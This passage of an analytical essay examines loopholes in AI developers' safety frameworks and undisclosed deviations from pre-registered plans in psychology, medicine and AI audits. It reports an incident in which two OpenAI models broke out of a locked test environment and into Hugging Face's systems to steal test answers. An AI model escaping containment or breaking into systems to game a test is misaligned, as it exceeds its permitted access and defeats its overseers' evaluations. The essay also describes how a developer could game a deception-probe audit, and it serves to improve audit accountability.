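OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently for the two abilities. It could not prove that the model was High in cybersecurity, but rated it High because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, but proceeded as if the model lacked the ability, despite some of its own evidence to the contrary. It wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. This evidence does not meet the framework's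 definition, which requires enough independence to carry out something like a whole cyberattack. But the framework gave no score at which a model would count as having long-range autonomy, and did not say what OpenAI would assume if it couldn't tell whether a model had it.

OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence, saying either that the safeguards apply "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or that they apply only above a given score on a named test.

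The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No public ruling appears to have followed, and the two sides still disagreed in July. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the California law. In the section on mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and does not tie misalignment safeguards to any level of cyber ability, so critics have much less to hold the company to.

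### The dispute over "Critical"

A similar argument began in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a locked test environment and then into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

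A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading. But he conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, than the ones the models had used. That phrase applies only to the first route to the threshold. On the second, the dispute would be over whether the attack was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and the framework defines neither.

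OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It did not explain how the break-in fitted that rating, or name the unreleased model that had taken part. It also announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the incident. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that by early September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical.

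The promised response was loosely worded too. OpenAI had committed to halt development "until we have specified" safeguards and security standards for Critical models. Taken literally, this meant OpenAI could end the halt by writing them down, although elsewhere in the framework it also required sufficient safeguards during development. In August it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Whether this counts as halting development depends on what "further development" covers and on whether a model that might be Critical triggers the halt.

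OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it would probably update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level.

### Exact numbers with an open scope

A numerical threshold does not bind a developer that can decide afterwards which models it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Its author, Gallagher, writes for the Midas Project, so this is a critic's account. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the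 model was for coding.

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google told the Midas Project that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations.

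Companies have a strong incentive to interpret such wording in their own favour. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original safety framework at the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But where the wording allows two reasonable decisions, a company under this pressure can choose the more convenient one without breaking its plan.

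## Deviations that are not disclosed

A precise plan stops a developer from choosing a convenient interpretation of it later, but the developer can still depart from the plan without saying so in the report. Undisclosed changes are common in psychology and medicine, and readers rarely notice them because few compare a report with its plan.

A deviation can take several forms. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues, 2025) compared plans with published articles for meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies. Some teams modified a decision. One, for example, replaced its registered check for missing studies with a different check. Another team registered which outcomes mattered most, then treated them all alike in the article. A third rated the quality of each included study, although its plan hadn't mentioned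 doing so.

### Why silence does the damage

Researchers deviate from their plans for many ordinary reasons, such as a reviewer asking for another analysis, the data violating an assumption of the planned test, or a typo in the plan. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that planned to test 80 children, recruited one too many by mistake, and reported 81. The paper also points out that sticking to a badly designed plan would be poor statistical judgement.

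Readers can weigh a deviation from the plan if they know about it. Otherwise, they will assume that the researchers followed the plan and didn't choose the analysis after seeing the data. If the researchers did choose it afterward, this flexibility can produce the high false-alarm rates that Simmons and colleagues found, and readers have less reason to suspect a false alarm than in a study with no plan.

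When deviations aren't disclosed, readers also can't tell good ones from bad ones, so they don't know which researchers to trust. One team might exclude a participant who fell asleep, and another might exclude a participant whose data weakened the effect.

### Twenty-seven studies with a badge

The journal *Psychological Science* awards a badge to articles whose authors have registered a plan. Claesen and colleagues collected all 23 articles that earned one between February 2015 and November 2017, which had 38 plans between them. They set aside 11 plans, four because they could not be sure which document was the final plan and seven because basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis were missing.

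Two raters compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis. They counted a deviation as disclosed only if the authors had fully reported it in the article, its supplementary files or the journal's disclosure form. They ignored anything clearly labelled as exploratory.

Two studies followed their plans on all six points, and one deviated but disclosed everything. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. In nine of those 24, the authors had not fully disclosed any of the deviations.

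| | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

The differences in sample size were usually small, and researchers disclosed about half of them. They were less open about exclusions and analyses, where a change made after seeing the data can do more to produce a wanted result. Twelve studies excluded data on grounds not in the plan, and only four fully disclosed this. One of those four is a good model. The researchers removed four participants who had clearly not followed the instructions, said that the plan did not cover this, and reported that including them changed none of the results.

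Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in their plans, and three of them disclosed this for every such analysis. Seven used a different statistical model from the one they had registered, and four of them disclosed the change. Five left out a planned analysis, and two of them disclosed the omission.

Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the researchers who wrote the articles, and 19 of the 23 replied. In response, Claesen's team changed 14 of its 162 ratings, mostly in the researchers' favour. Eight disagreements remained, six of them over sample sizes. Some researchers had not reported a planned step because they considered it routine, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. In those cases, they may have followed the plan but reported it incompletely.

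The raters recorded no deviation when a plan was too vague for them to tell whether the researchers had followed it. A researcher with a vague plan could therefore appear to deviate less than one with a strict plan.

Claesen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether researchers deliberately left out deviations, and they did not measure whether any deviation changed a result. The sample is also small and comes from one journal, at a time when pre-registration was new to psychology.

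### Whether practice has improved

Inexperience does not seem to be the whole explanation. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared 300 studies with their plans and found frequent undisclosed deviations. The inconsistencies were mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria, while researchers kept more closely to their plans for measuring variables. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) reports that these articles appeared between 2017 and 2020 and had all earned a badge or a prize for pre-registration. Consistency did not differ over time, although Heirene and colleagues had seen some improvement in gambling studies. Spitzer and colleagues also found undeclared deviations in most of the more recent articles they checked.

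The problem looks worse in meta-analyses. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found that researchers had pre-registered 382 of the 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021. They drew 100 of the 382 at random and checked 23 decisions in each. All 100 deviated from their plans, with a median of nine deviations overall and a median of eight undisclosed deviations.

Researchers were most likely to disclose deviations from the rules on which studies to include, but they disclosed only about a quarter of those. For seven of the 23 decisions, including how to search for studies and how to screen them, no article disclosed any deviations.

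Part of the difference from Claesen and colleagues' results arises because Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted a deviation whenever an article described a decision that its plan had left out. The typical plan covered only 13 of the 23 decisions, so many of these deviations are gaps in a vague plan. But the articles still didn't tell readers that researchers had made those decisions after registering.

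Ofosu and Posner found a similar pattern in economics and political science. Claesen and colleagues report that 18% of the papers Ofosu and Posner examined tested unregistered hypotheses, and 82% of those papers did not disclose this.

### Why researchers keep quiet

Few of these researchers are likely to be hiding anything. The psychologist Clayson studied pre-registration in research on event-related potentials, which are brain responses recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Clayson told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that failing to follow a plan does not imply fraud. Researchers are short of time and may not bother to report a small change that they don't expect to affect the results. But Clayson also said that nobody really knows how much many of these decisions affect the analysis. Researchers who don't report a change are therefore often guessing that it was harmless.

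Disclosing deviations can also damage a study's credibility. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists about pre-registration, found that 17% of those who had tried it had seen a study lose credibility because of deviations. Among those who hadn't tried it, 45% worried that this would happen.

Researchers who don't disclose deviations run little risk, because reviewers rarely check the article against the plan. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an examination of 201 pre-registered articles in the PLOS journals. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan in their reports, and 10% discussed how it related to the finished article. Until this changes, a researcher who discloses deviations will look less careful than one who made just as many and disclosed none.

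### Hypotheses that appear and disappear

Researchers also change what they say they were testing. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 plans with those in the published articles. Of the studies assessed, 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added one. In 18%, the researchers changed the direction of a prediction, for example by predicting in the article that a treatment would lower a score after registering that it would raise it.

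If the added hypotheses came from HARKing, we would expect them to be supported more often. The study did not find sufficient evidence that either the added or the changed hypotheses were. This counts against the most cynical interpretation, though some researchers may still have chosen hypotheses to fit their results. Others may have dropped a prediction to save space or added one because a reviewer asked.

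### Clinical trials

Medicine has much more data, but it is less clear how many of the changes went undisclosed. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) reviewed 89 articles that had compared registrations or protocols with publications, nearly all of them in medical research. It combined the results of the 70 articles, covering 6,314 studies, that had looked at primary outcomes, the main measures by which researchers judge whether a treatment works.

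The group estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some were large. In one study, the researchers registered sharpness of vision at six months as the primary outcome, but published the rate of new short-sightedness over three years. Discrepancy rates varied so much across the articles that the rate in another similar article could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 68%.

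This estimate includes changes that researchers openly reported. The group had wanted to count only undisclosed changes to plans registered before the study began, but 57 of the 89 articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed their changes, and many did not make clear when researchers had registered their plans. The estimate therefore does not show that a third of trials secretly switch their main outcome.

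However, disclosure seems to be rare. In the 21 articles that gave enough information, between 4% and 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed one.

The group also found that between 49% and 66% of the discrepancies favoured statistically significant results, a range that includes an almost even split. Industry-funded studies were less likely than others to have an outcome discrepancy, even though a lot of money depends on their results. One possible reason is that drug regulators examine companies' trial protocols closely. Few AI developers face a comparable check on their test plans.

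### A retraction over the word "pre-registered"

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had produced 16 new findings, and each laboratory then tried to replicate all 16, including its own. They succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about half in earlier replication projects. Protzko and colleagues credited this to careful methods, including pre-registration. They stated that they had pre-registered both the individual experiments and the analyses for the project as a whole.

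Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, compared the article with the registered documents. The laboratories had registered plans for the individual experiments, but the plan for the whole project was about whether effects shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. It did not cover the analyses behind the claim in the article's title.

The editors retracted the article in September 2024. They wrote in the retraction note that the authors had not pre-registered the measures and analyses supporting the main claim, although they said they had, and had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data. The editors also said that the article misstated what the project had been designed to test and did not fully report its data and analyses. All the authors agreed to the retraction because the article wrongly stated that the whole project was pre-registered, but they disputed the editors' other concerns.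 The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

Several authors were well-known advocates of pre-registration, so ignorance of the practice can't explain the error. It is easy to describe a large project as "pre-registered" when only some of its parts are. A developer could make the same mistake by registering ten separate tests of a model, then combining the results into an overall verdict of "low risk" with a rule it chose after seeing the scores.

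### How to report a deviation

Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues recommend listing deviations in a table, as Willroth and Atherton propose in *Best Laid Plans* (2024). For each deviation, the table lists the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, and why. It also shows whether they made the change before or after seeing the data or results, and how the change might affect a reader's interpretation.

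*Loss avoidance during social interactions*, a report on a series of psychology experiments, has a simpler table of this kind. In one experiment, the researchers excluded a participant after realising that this person had taken part in an earlier experiment. They also skipped planned follow-up analyses of two expected effects because neither effect was significant. A third entry covers only the renaming of some categories. A reader can see in about a minute that none of these deviations is alarming.

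Other changes are harder to judge. Lakens, in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), suggests asking how a deviation affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A severe test is one that would probably have shown the claim to be wrong if it were wrong. Excluding someone who took part twice makes the conclusion more valid and barely affects severity, because the reason has nothing to do with that person's answers. Excluding someone because their answers look odd may also make the conclusion more valid, but it makes the test less severe if the researchers would have kept equally odd answers that supported their hypothesis.

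Claesen and colleagues want researchers to disclose deviations in the main text or link to them directly from it. They also suggest running both the planned analysis and the preferred one to see how much the change affected the result. This is often the most useful thing a researcher can do, because if both analyses give the same answer, the reader doesn't need to decide whether the reason for deviating was good.

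### What a developer could change without saying so

By analogy, a developer could change a registered audit by dropping a test, moving a threshold, testing a different checkpoint, or replacing a measurement with expert judgement. Each change would be easy to justify and easy to leave out of a report.

Suppose the developer in the example audit runs its 1,000 prompts and the probe flags 14, so the model fails. Six of the 14 come from a batch of 60 prompts written from the same template. The developer looks at the template, decides it is ambiguous, and removes the whole batch. The probe has now flagged 8 of 940 prompts, which is fewer than ten and less than 1%, so the model passes.

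The template may really be ambiguous. Faulty test items are common, as Dong (2026) found in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, which measured how well one AI model detects errors in another's work. The study included 74 reports of scientific results that were supposed to be free of errors, and the AI auditor flagged 12. Dong's team, which consisted largely of an AI agent, read these flags one by one and concluded that eight had correctly identified mistakes in how the reports were constructed.

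But the developer in the example looked for faults only because the model had failed, and would probably have left the same template alone if the model had passed. Dong avoided this problem by preregistering that every flag on a supposedly clean item would get a second look. A developer could similarly commit to checking every template, either before the audit or afterwards whatever the result.

Undisclosed deviations can lead readers to underestimate the risk that a model is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this risk is 10% before testing, and that a developer registers three independent tests, all of which the model must pass. A faulty model passes each test half the time, and a sound model passes each one 95% of the time. If the model passes all three, the risk that it is faulty falls to 1.6%. If the developer is willing to drop one failed test without saying so, a report showing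 only passes lowers the risk to just 5.3%, but a reader who doesn't know this will still believe it is 1.6%.

If the developer discloses that it dropped a failed test, the risk depends on whether the test was broken. If it was broken, the reader can ignore the failure, and the two passes put the risk at 3.0%. If the test worked, two passes and a failure put the risk at 24%, which is higher than before the audit. The reader therefore needs to know why the developer dropped the test and what evidence supports that reason.

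### Moved thresholds and swapped checkpoints

Changing a threshold can reverse a conclusion without any change in the model. Dong had two AI auditors read 110 faulty programs eight times each. Under the registered rule, a fault counted as caught only if the auditor rated a problem serious enough to block the program. The first auditor caught 33 faults and the second caught four. When Dong counted problems of any severity, the first caught 38 and the second caught 65. The second auditor's false alarm rate on correct programs also rose, from 3% to 34%.

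Dong reported both results and labelled the looser rule exploratory. A company selling the second auditor could have published only the looser result, and a reader without the plan would have had no reason to object.

In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept the predictions of several language-processing systems fixed and changed only the scoring. In their main set of comparisons, two systems swapped places in 13 cases. Ten of these came from switching the cutoff for accepting a prediction between a fixed value and one chosen to suit the system. An auditor who moves a probe's cutoff makes much the same kind of change.

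A swapped checkpoint is harder to spot because every number in the report can be correct. A developer might register an audit of the final model, run it three weeks early to meet a deadline, and then continue training. The published result would be accurate for the earlier checkpoint, which nobody outside the company will use. To disclose this properly, the developer would have to identify the checkpoint, describe the later training, and say which tests it repeated on the released version.

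### When staff opinion replaces a test

Developers sometimes stop relying on a test because it is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. For most benchmarks this is a good reason. But on a test of dangerous abilities, a near-perfect score is the warning the test was designed to provide, so a developer that drops the test at this point loses some of its evidence that the model might be dangerous.

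Anthropic disclosed a change of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). It wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so these could no longer help rule out the level of ability that would trigger stricter safeguards. It still published the scores, but based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

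Anthropic does not appear to have pre-registered these tests, so this was not a deviation from a registered plan, but it shows why disclosure matters. Readers of the system card can see that the conclusion rests on 16 people who work for the company, and can discount it for that reason. If Anthropic had reported only that the model fell below the threshold, readers might have assumed that the automated tests supported this.

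A developer can register a rule for saturation. For example, a score above 90% might count as a failed audit unless a harder test, named in the plan, shows that the model lacks the ability.

### What a log of amendments looks like

Both of these 2026 papers on AI evaluation are examples of thorough disclosure. Neither is a developer's audit of its own model, but the researchers faced similar problems: many runs, frequent mistakes and plans that needed changing.

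Dong used numbered amendments, each recording what the researchers knew at the time. If they had already seen interim results, the report says so and discusses whether the change could have favoured the hypothesis. Dong separately lists deviations discovered only afterwards, such as a spending safeguard narrower than the registered one. These do not count as amendments because nobody had decided on them in advance.

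According to the record, the researchers committed one amendment to the log only after two pilot runs that it was supposed to govern, and another at the same time as the test items it covered. They wrote one registration a day after computing the result, in a document that claimed the registration came first, and later withdrew it. Another amendment barred an AI model from one rating task because of a conflict of interest, but the model remained a judge and reviewer in the same study. Dong says this applied the standard unevenly. An outsider would have struggled to discover most of this from the results alone.

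Lu and colleagues logged 147 amendments, all time-stamped. They provide a sheet with a one-line summary of each, and they mention the amendments that affect a hypothesis where they matter in the paper. In the abstract, for instance, they disclose that they froze the plan before choosing the margin for treating two scoring methods as equivalent, so a reader learns this without opening the log.

They also reported registered predictions that failed. They had predicted a correlation of at least 0.7 between two quantities and found −0.96. They argue that the test was too poorly designed to settle the question, because it used only six data points from two tasks, but they still report it as a failure. They had also promised that their software would correctly locate at least 99% of planted errors, and they recorded a failure when it located 98.19%.

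### Whether anyone can use 147 entries

At two minutes per entry, reading the full log would take almost five hours, and checking each entry against the data would take far longer. Few readers of a safety audit will do this. They also learn little from the number of entries, because a careful team might log 147 trivial corrections, while a careless or dishonest one might log two and leave out the change that turned a failure into a pass.

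The summary sheet and the notes in the text make the log much easier to use, but readers then depend on Lu and colleagues to decide which amendments affect a hypothesis. A developer in the same position could file an important change as housekeeping. An outsider could test for this by reading a random sample of the entries. If the developer had misfiled 15 of 147 entries, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. A single misfiled entry is enough to change a verdict, but if there were only one, the sample would include it only 14% of the time.

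An AI model could read every entry in the log in minutes. Dong had a second model review each report against the raw records, and found that model reliable at recalculating figures but unreliable at interpretation. Deciding whether an amendment could have favoured the developer largely requires interpretation, so a model could help find suspicious entries but could not establish that the rest are harmless.

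A developer can spare readers most of this work by splitting the log into amendments made before anyone had seen relevant results and amendments made after. The earlier ones can rarely bias the outcome, so readers can mostly skip them. For the later ones, the developer should report the verdicts under the original and amended plans side by side, wherever the original analysis is still possible. In the example audit, that would mean publishing "14 of 1,000, fail" beside "8 of 940, pass".

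## Plans registered after the results are known

Researchers who already know their results can register a plan that matches them. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, named this practice PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known". Such a study looks better than most honest ones because it follows its plan exactly and its predictions come true.

### How PARKing works

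In Yamada's example, a researcher runs a paper questionnaire without registering anything, gets results that support the hypothesis, and writes a manuscript. The researcher then registers the manuscript's introduction and methods as a plan, copies the answers into a new spreadsheet so that the file is dated after the registration, and submits the article as a pre-registered study. If the first experiment fails, a determined researcher can repeat it until one works and register only then.

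Yamada thinks registering a plan after seeing the results tempts people who would never invent data. The data are real and only the reported order of events is false, whereas fabrication is clear misconduct and carries penalties.

One partial defence is the registered report, an article whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before the researchers collect data. Reviewers often ask for changes to the method, and data collected beforehand would not reflect those changes. Yamada expects this to reduce PARKing somewhat, but not at journals with poor peer review.

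Registering a plan late does not always weaken the result. If a researcher ran a single analysis and would have published it whatever it found, the evidence is as strong as it would have been with an earlier plan. But readers can't distinguish this researcher from one who tried ten analyses, and the false date makes the distinction seem unnecessary.

### What time stamps and hashes prove

A time stamp shows only when a plan existed, so readers also need to know the earliest date the results could have existed.

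Hashing the results doesn't show when the developer first had them. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its plan on 1 March and the hash of its results on 10 March. Anyone can later confirm that neither file has changed, but the developer could have had the results since February. The dates on the data files are also unreliable because, as Yamada points out, people can forge them by resetting a computer's clock.

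The earliest possible date for the final run has to come from something the researchers don't control. If a public body announces a random number on 5 March and the developer uses it to pick the test prompts, the final run cannot have happened before 5 March. Even then, the developer may already have tried the same method on similar prompts.

Without an event like this, readers have to take the researchers' word for when the study began. The main US registry of clinical trials records when researchers register, but lets them edit the start date they entered. In *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, Holst and Carlisle (2024) followed 11,908 trials registered there in 2015. In 235 of them (2%), the researchers registered after the start date they first entered, then changed that date so that registration seemed to have come first. About two thirds made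 the change after the trial had ended.

Holst and Carlisle found published articles for 113 of the 235 trials. None mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the researchers had registered the trial in advance. Some of the edits may be honest corrections, and there is no direct evidence of intent. The registry keeps old versions of each entry, so outsiders can find the edits, but someone who reads only the current page will not.

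### How much the researchers had seen

Researchers may know all or only some of their results before registering. Suppose a treatment does nothing and the researchers could choose any of five independent outcomes as their main one. They look at whatever data they have, register the outcome that looks most promising, and test it for an effect in one direction at the usual 5% level. The false-alarm rate depends on what data they had seen before registering and whether they reuse it in the test.

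| What the researchers had seen before registering | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| No data | 5% |
| A pilot study, which they leave out of the final analysis | 5% |
| The first tenth of the data, which they keep in the final analysis | 9% |
| The first half of the data, which they keep in the final analysis | 17% |
| All the data | 23% |

A pilot study does no harm here because its participants are not in the main study. But if the researchers add the pilot participants to the final sample because the pilot went well, they are in the same position as someone who looked at interim data.

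If researchers have already explored a dataset, the chance of a false alarm can be higher than in the last row, because they have probably made far more than five comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance is 64%. The editors who retracted the Protzko article had a similar concern. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* that verifying that a plan came before the analysis is a major challenge for studies of existing data.

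### Late registration in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on timing because trial registries record both a registration date and a start date. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires researchers to register a trial by the time the first patient enrols, with no grace period. Under ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, the registration date is the date researchers first submitted their registration. The rule covers trials that began on or after 1 July 2005, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*.

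Other definitions are looser, which makes rates hard to compare. *Tracking the timely dissemination of clinical studies* notes that US law allows 21 days after the first patient enrols, and that one study of trial publication allowed 60 days.

Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, examined 439 registered trials published in ten leading US specialty journals, all of which required registration. Even with a 30-day grace period, researchers had registered 99 of the trials (23%) late, with a median delay of eight months. For 67 trials (15%), the delay was long enough that the researchers could have seen the main outcome for the first patients before registering. Among the 302 trials with a recorded completion date, researchers had registered seven (2%) after collecting all the data on the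 main outcome. Researchers acknowledged the delay in their article for only one of the 99 late trials.

These figures show how many researchers could have fitted a plan to their results, but there is little sign that many did. Gopal and colleagues compared trials registered before any outcome data were available with a group that combined unregistered trials and those registered later. Favourable results were more common in the combined group (76% against 64%), but the difference did not meet their threshold for significance. Most of the gap comes from the unregistered trials. Of the 61 trials registered late, 42 (69%) had favourable results.

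The late registration of the seven trials registered after data collection ended looks more like carelessness than dishonesty. Only one of them published main outcomes that matched the registered ones, and anyone who wrote a plan to fit the results would have made sure they matched.

Late registration has become less common at German university medical centres. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* reports that researchers there registered on time 33% of the trials that started in 2006 and 75% of those that started in 2018. But of the 39 late registrations that *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* identified among COVID-19 trials, researchers filed 11 after the trial had ended. They filed 16 within 30 days of the trial's start and the other 12 later, but before it ended.

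### What researchers say about late registration

Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, studied trials that the journal's editors had flagged for possible registration problems. From 2021, the submission form asked researchers whether they had registered their trial in advance. Of the 72 teams that had registered late and answered the question, 60 said they had registered in advance.

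Some of these answers were probably honest mistakes. Blanco and colleagues suggest that researchers may not have realised their study counted as a clinical trial, may have confused ethics approval with registration, or may have relied on the 21 days that US law allows for registration. One team had tried to register on time but entered the wrong email address. Other researchers may have suspected that a truthful answer would get the paper rejected.

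Blanco and colleagues traced 176 rejected trials, submitted between 2019 and 2021, that researchers had registered late, in an unapproved registry or not at all. Journals eventually published 155 of them, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only 24 of the 155 articles openly acknowledged the registration problem.

Legal duties may work better than journal policies. In Gopal and colleagues' sample, researchers registered 18% of drug, device and vaccine trials late, compared with 44% of trials of other treatments, which the US law does not cover. This gap could have other causes, such as the experience of the companies that run drug trials.

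### Psychology and economics

There seems to be no good estimate of how common PARKing is in psychology. The closest evidence is a survey of just over 2,000 psychologists, reported by the British Psychological Society. Averaging their answers about themselves and about others gives a figure of 54% who had reported unexpected findings as expected. That is HARKing, which only requires a misleading sentence in an article. Some people who would do that might balk at creating the false record that PARKing requires.

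*Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* (2024) predicts that PARKing will spread once researchers treat pre-registration as a badge to earn. This prediction is plausible because HARKing spread in much the same way when journals wanted confirmed hypotheses.

The main registry for randomised trials in economics openly accepts late entries. According to J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry*, the share of entries filed before the intervention started rose from about 30% in 2013 to over 56% in 2021 and 2022. The late filings are not PARKing, because an entry that is visibly late misleads nobody. In *Research Registries*, Abrams, Libgober and List (2020) nevertheless argue for closing the registry to completed trials, because in their economic model this could increase the share of trials that researchers register at all.

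Reviewers are unlikely to catch PARKing by reading plans. In Imai and colleagues' survey of 519 experimental economists, 70% said they checked plans at least some of the time when reviewing. Such checks can expose an undisclosed deviation, but a plan written from the results will match the article. Dates sometimes reveal PARKing, though a careful researcher would avoid leaving these clues. Gopal and colleagues found two trials whose researchers had registered them after submitting the manuscript, and shared data can contain collection dates earlier than the plan.

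### Plans filed while a model is training

AI developers have good reasons to test a model before it is finished. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes a commitment sixteen companies made in 2024 to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training where appropriate. A company that does this may have months of test results by the time it registers an audit plan. It could truthfully say that it filed the plan before training ended, even though the people who wrote the plan had already seen how a nearly identical model scored.

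No developer appears to have been caught registering a plan after the results were known. In the closest documented case in AI research, Dong's team wrote its registration a day after computing the result and disclosed this itself.

In psychology, pilot participants and main participants are different people, but a developer that pilots an audit on a late checkpoint is closer to testing the same person twice, because the checkpoint resembles the final model.

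Suppose the developer in the example audit registers a precise plan that names one layer for the probe. Before filing the plan, the developer tries five layers on the latest checkpoint and picks one that gave a clean result. If all five fail, it picks one at random. The layers are independent, and the pass rates and the 10% starting risk are the same as in the earlier calculations.

The value of the final result then depends on how well the checkpoint predicts the finished model. Suppose each layer's verdict carries over to the finished model 30% of the time if the checkpoint is taken halfway through training, 80% of the time if it is taken when training is 90% complete, and always if it is taken at the end. When a verdict doesn't carry over, the finished model gets an independent one for that layer. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for deception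 probes.

| When the developer files the plan | Faulty model passes | Sound model passes | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before running any tests | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| At 50% of training | 34% | 93% | 3.9% |
| At 90% of training | 58% | 98% | 6.1% |
| At 100% of training | 67% | over 99.9% | 7.0% |

At 50%, the model will still change a lot and may not yet have developed the fault, so picking a layer that looks clean gives the developer only a modest advantage. At 90%, the developer gets most of the advantage available at 100%. At 100%, the developer can run the whole audit on the finished model before filing the plan. This is full PARKing, and the clean result is no stronger evidence than the best of five undisclosed audits. In every case, a reader who trusts the filing will believe the risk is 2.4%.

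The filing date matters only because of what the developer could have tested by then. A developer that files at 90% but has run no tests belongs in the top row, while one that files at 10% may already have tuned the probe on its previous model, which could be quite similar to the new one.

"Before training concludes" is also ambiguous. A developer could meet that deadline by filing after the main training, with only a small adjustment left. But later rounds of training sometimes change behaviour a great deal, which makes earlier tests less informative about the final model. A plan therefore has to list which stages are complete and which are still to come.

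### What the developer would have to declare

A developer registering a plan can declare what it already knows about its model, because it can't be expected to stop testing for the sake of a cleaner plan. The entries below are for a hypothetical plan registered late in the main training.

| What to declare | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tests already run | This probe at layers 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and an earlier probe that we abandoned |
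| Models and checkpoints tested | Our previous model, and checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 85% of the main training, identified by the hashes of their weights |
| Results | At the 85% checkpoint, layer 40 flagged 7 of 1,000 prompts and the other layers flagged between 12 and 31 |
| Who saw the results | Two of the three authors of this plan, and the head of training |
| What we changed because of them | We chose layer 40 for the audit. We did not change the training |
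| Training still to come | The last 15% of the main training and all later adjustments |

A reader of this filing would see that the developer had chosen the only layer that passed, and would give a clean result much less weight. The names matter because people who haven't seen the results cannot fit a plan to them. A developer could ask a separate team to write the plan, but this only works if the team can't access the test results and doesn't hear about them from colleagues.

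The entry on changes matters because a model that the developer retrained after a failed test may only have learned to hide the fault.

Outsiders can't easily check these declarations, just as they can't easily check the start date of a clinical trial. But a developer that leaves a test out of a signed list has made a specific false statement, which company records or a former employee could contradict. If nobody asks for the list, the developer can keep quiet about the test without lying.

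### Registering for the next model

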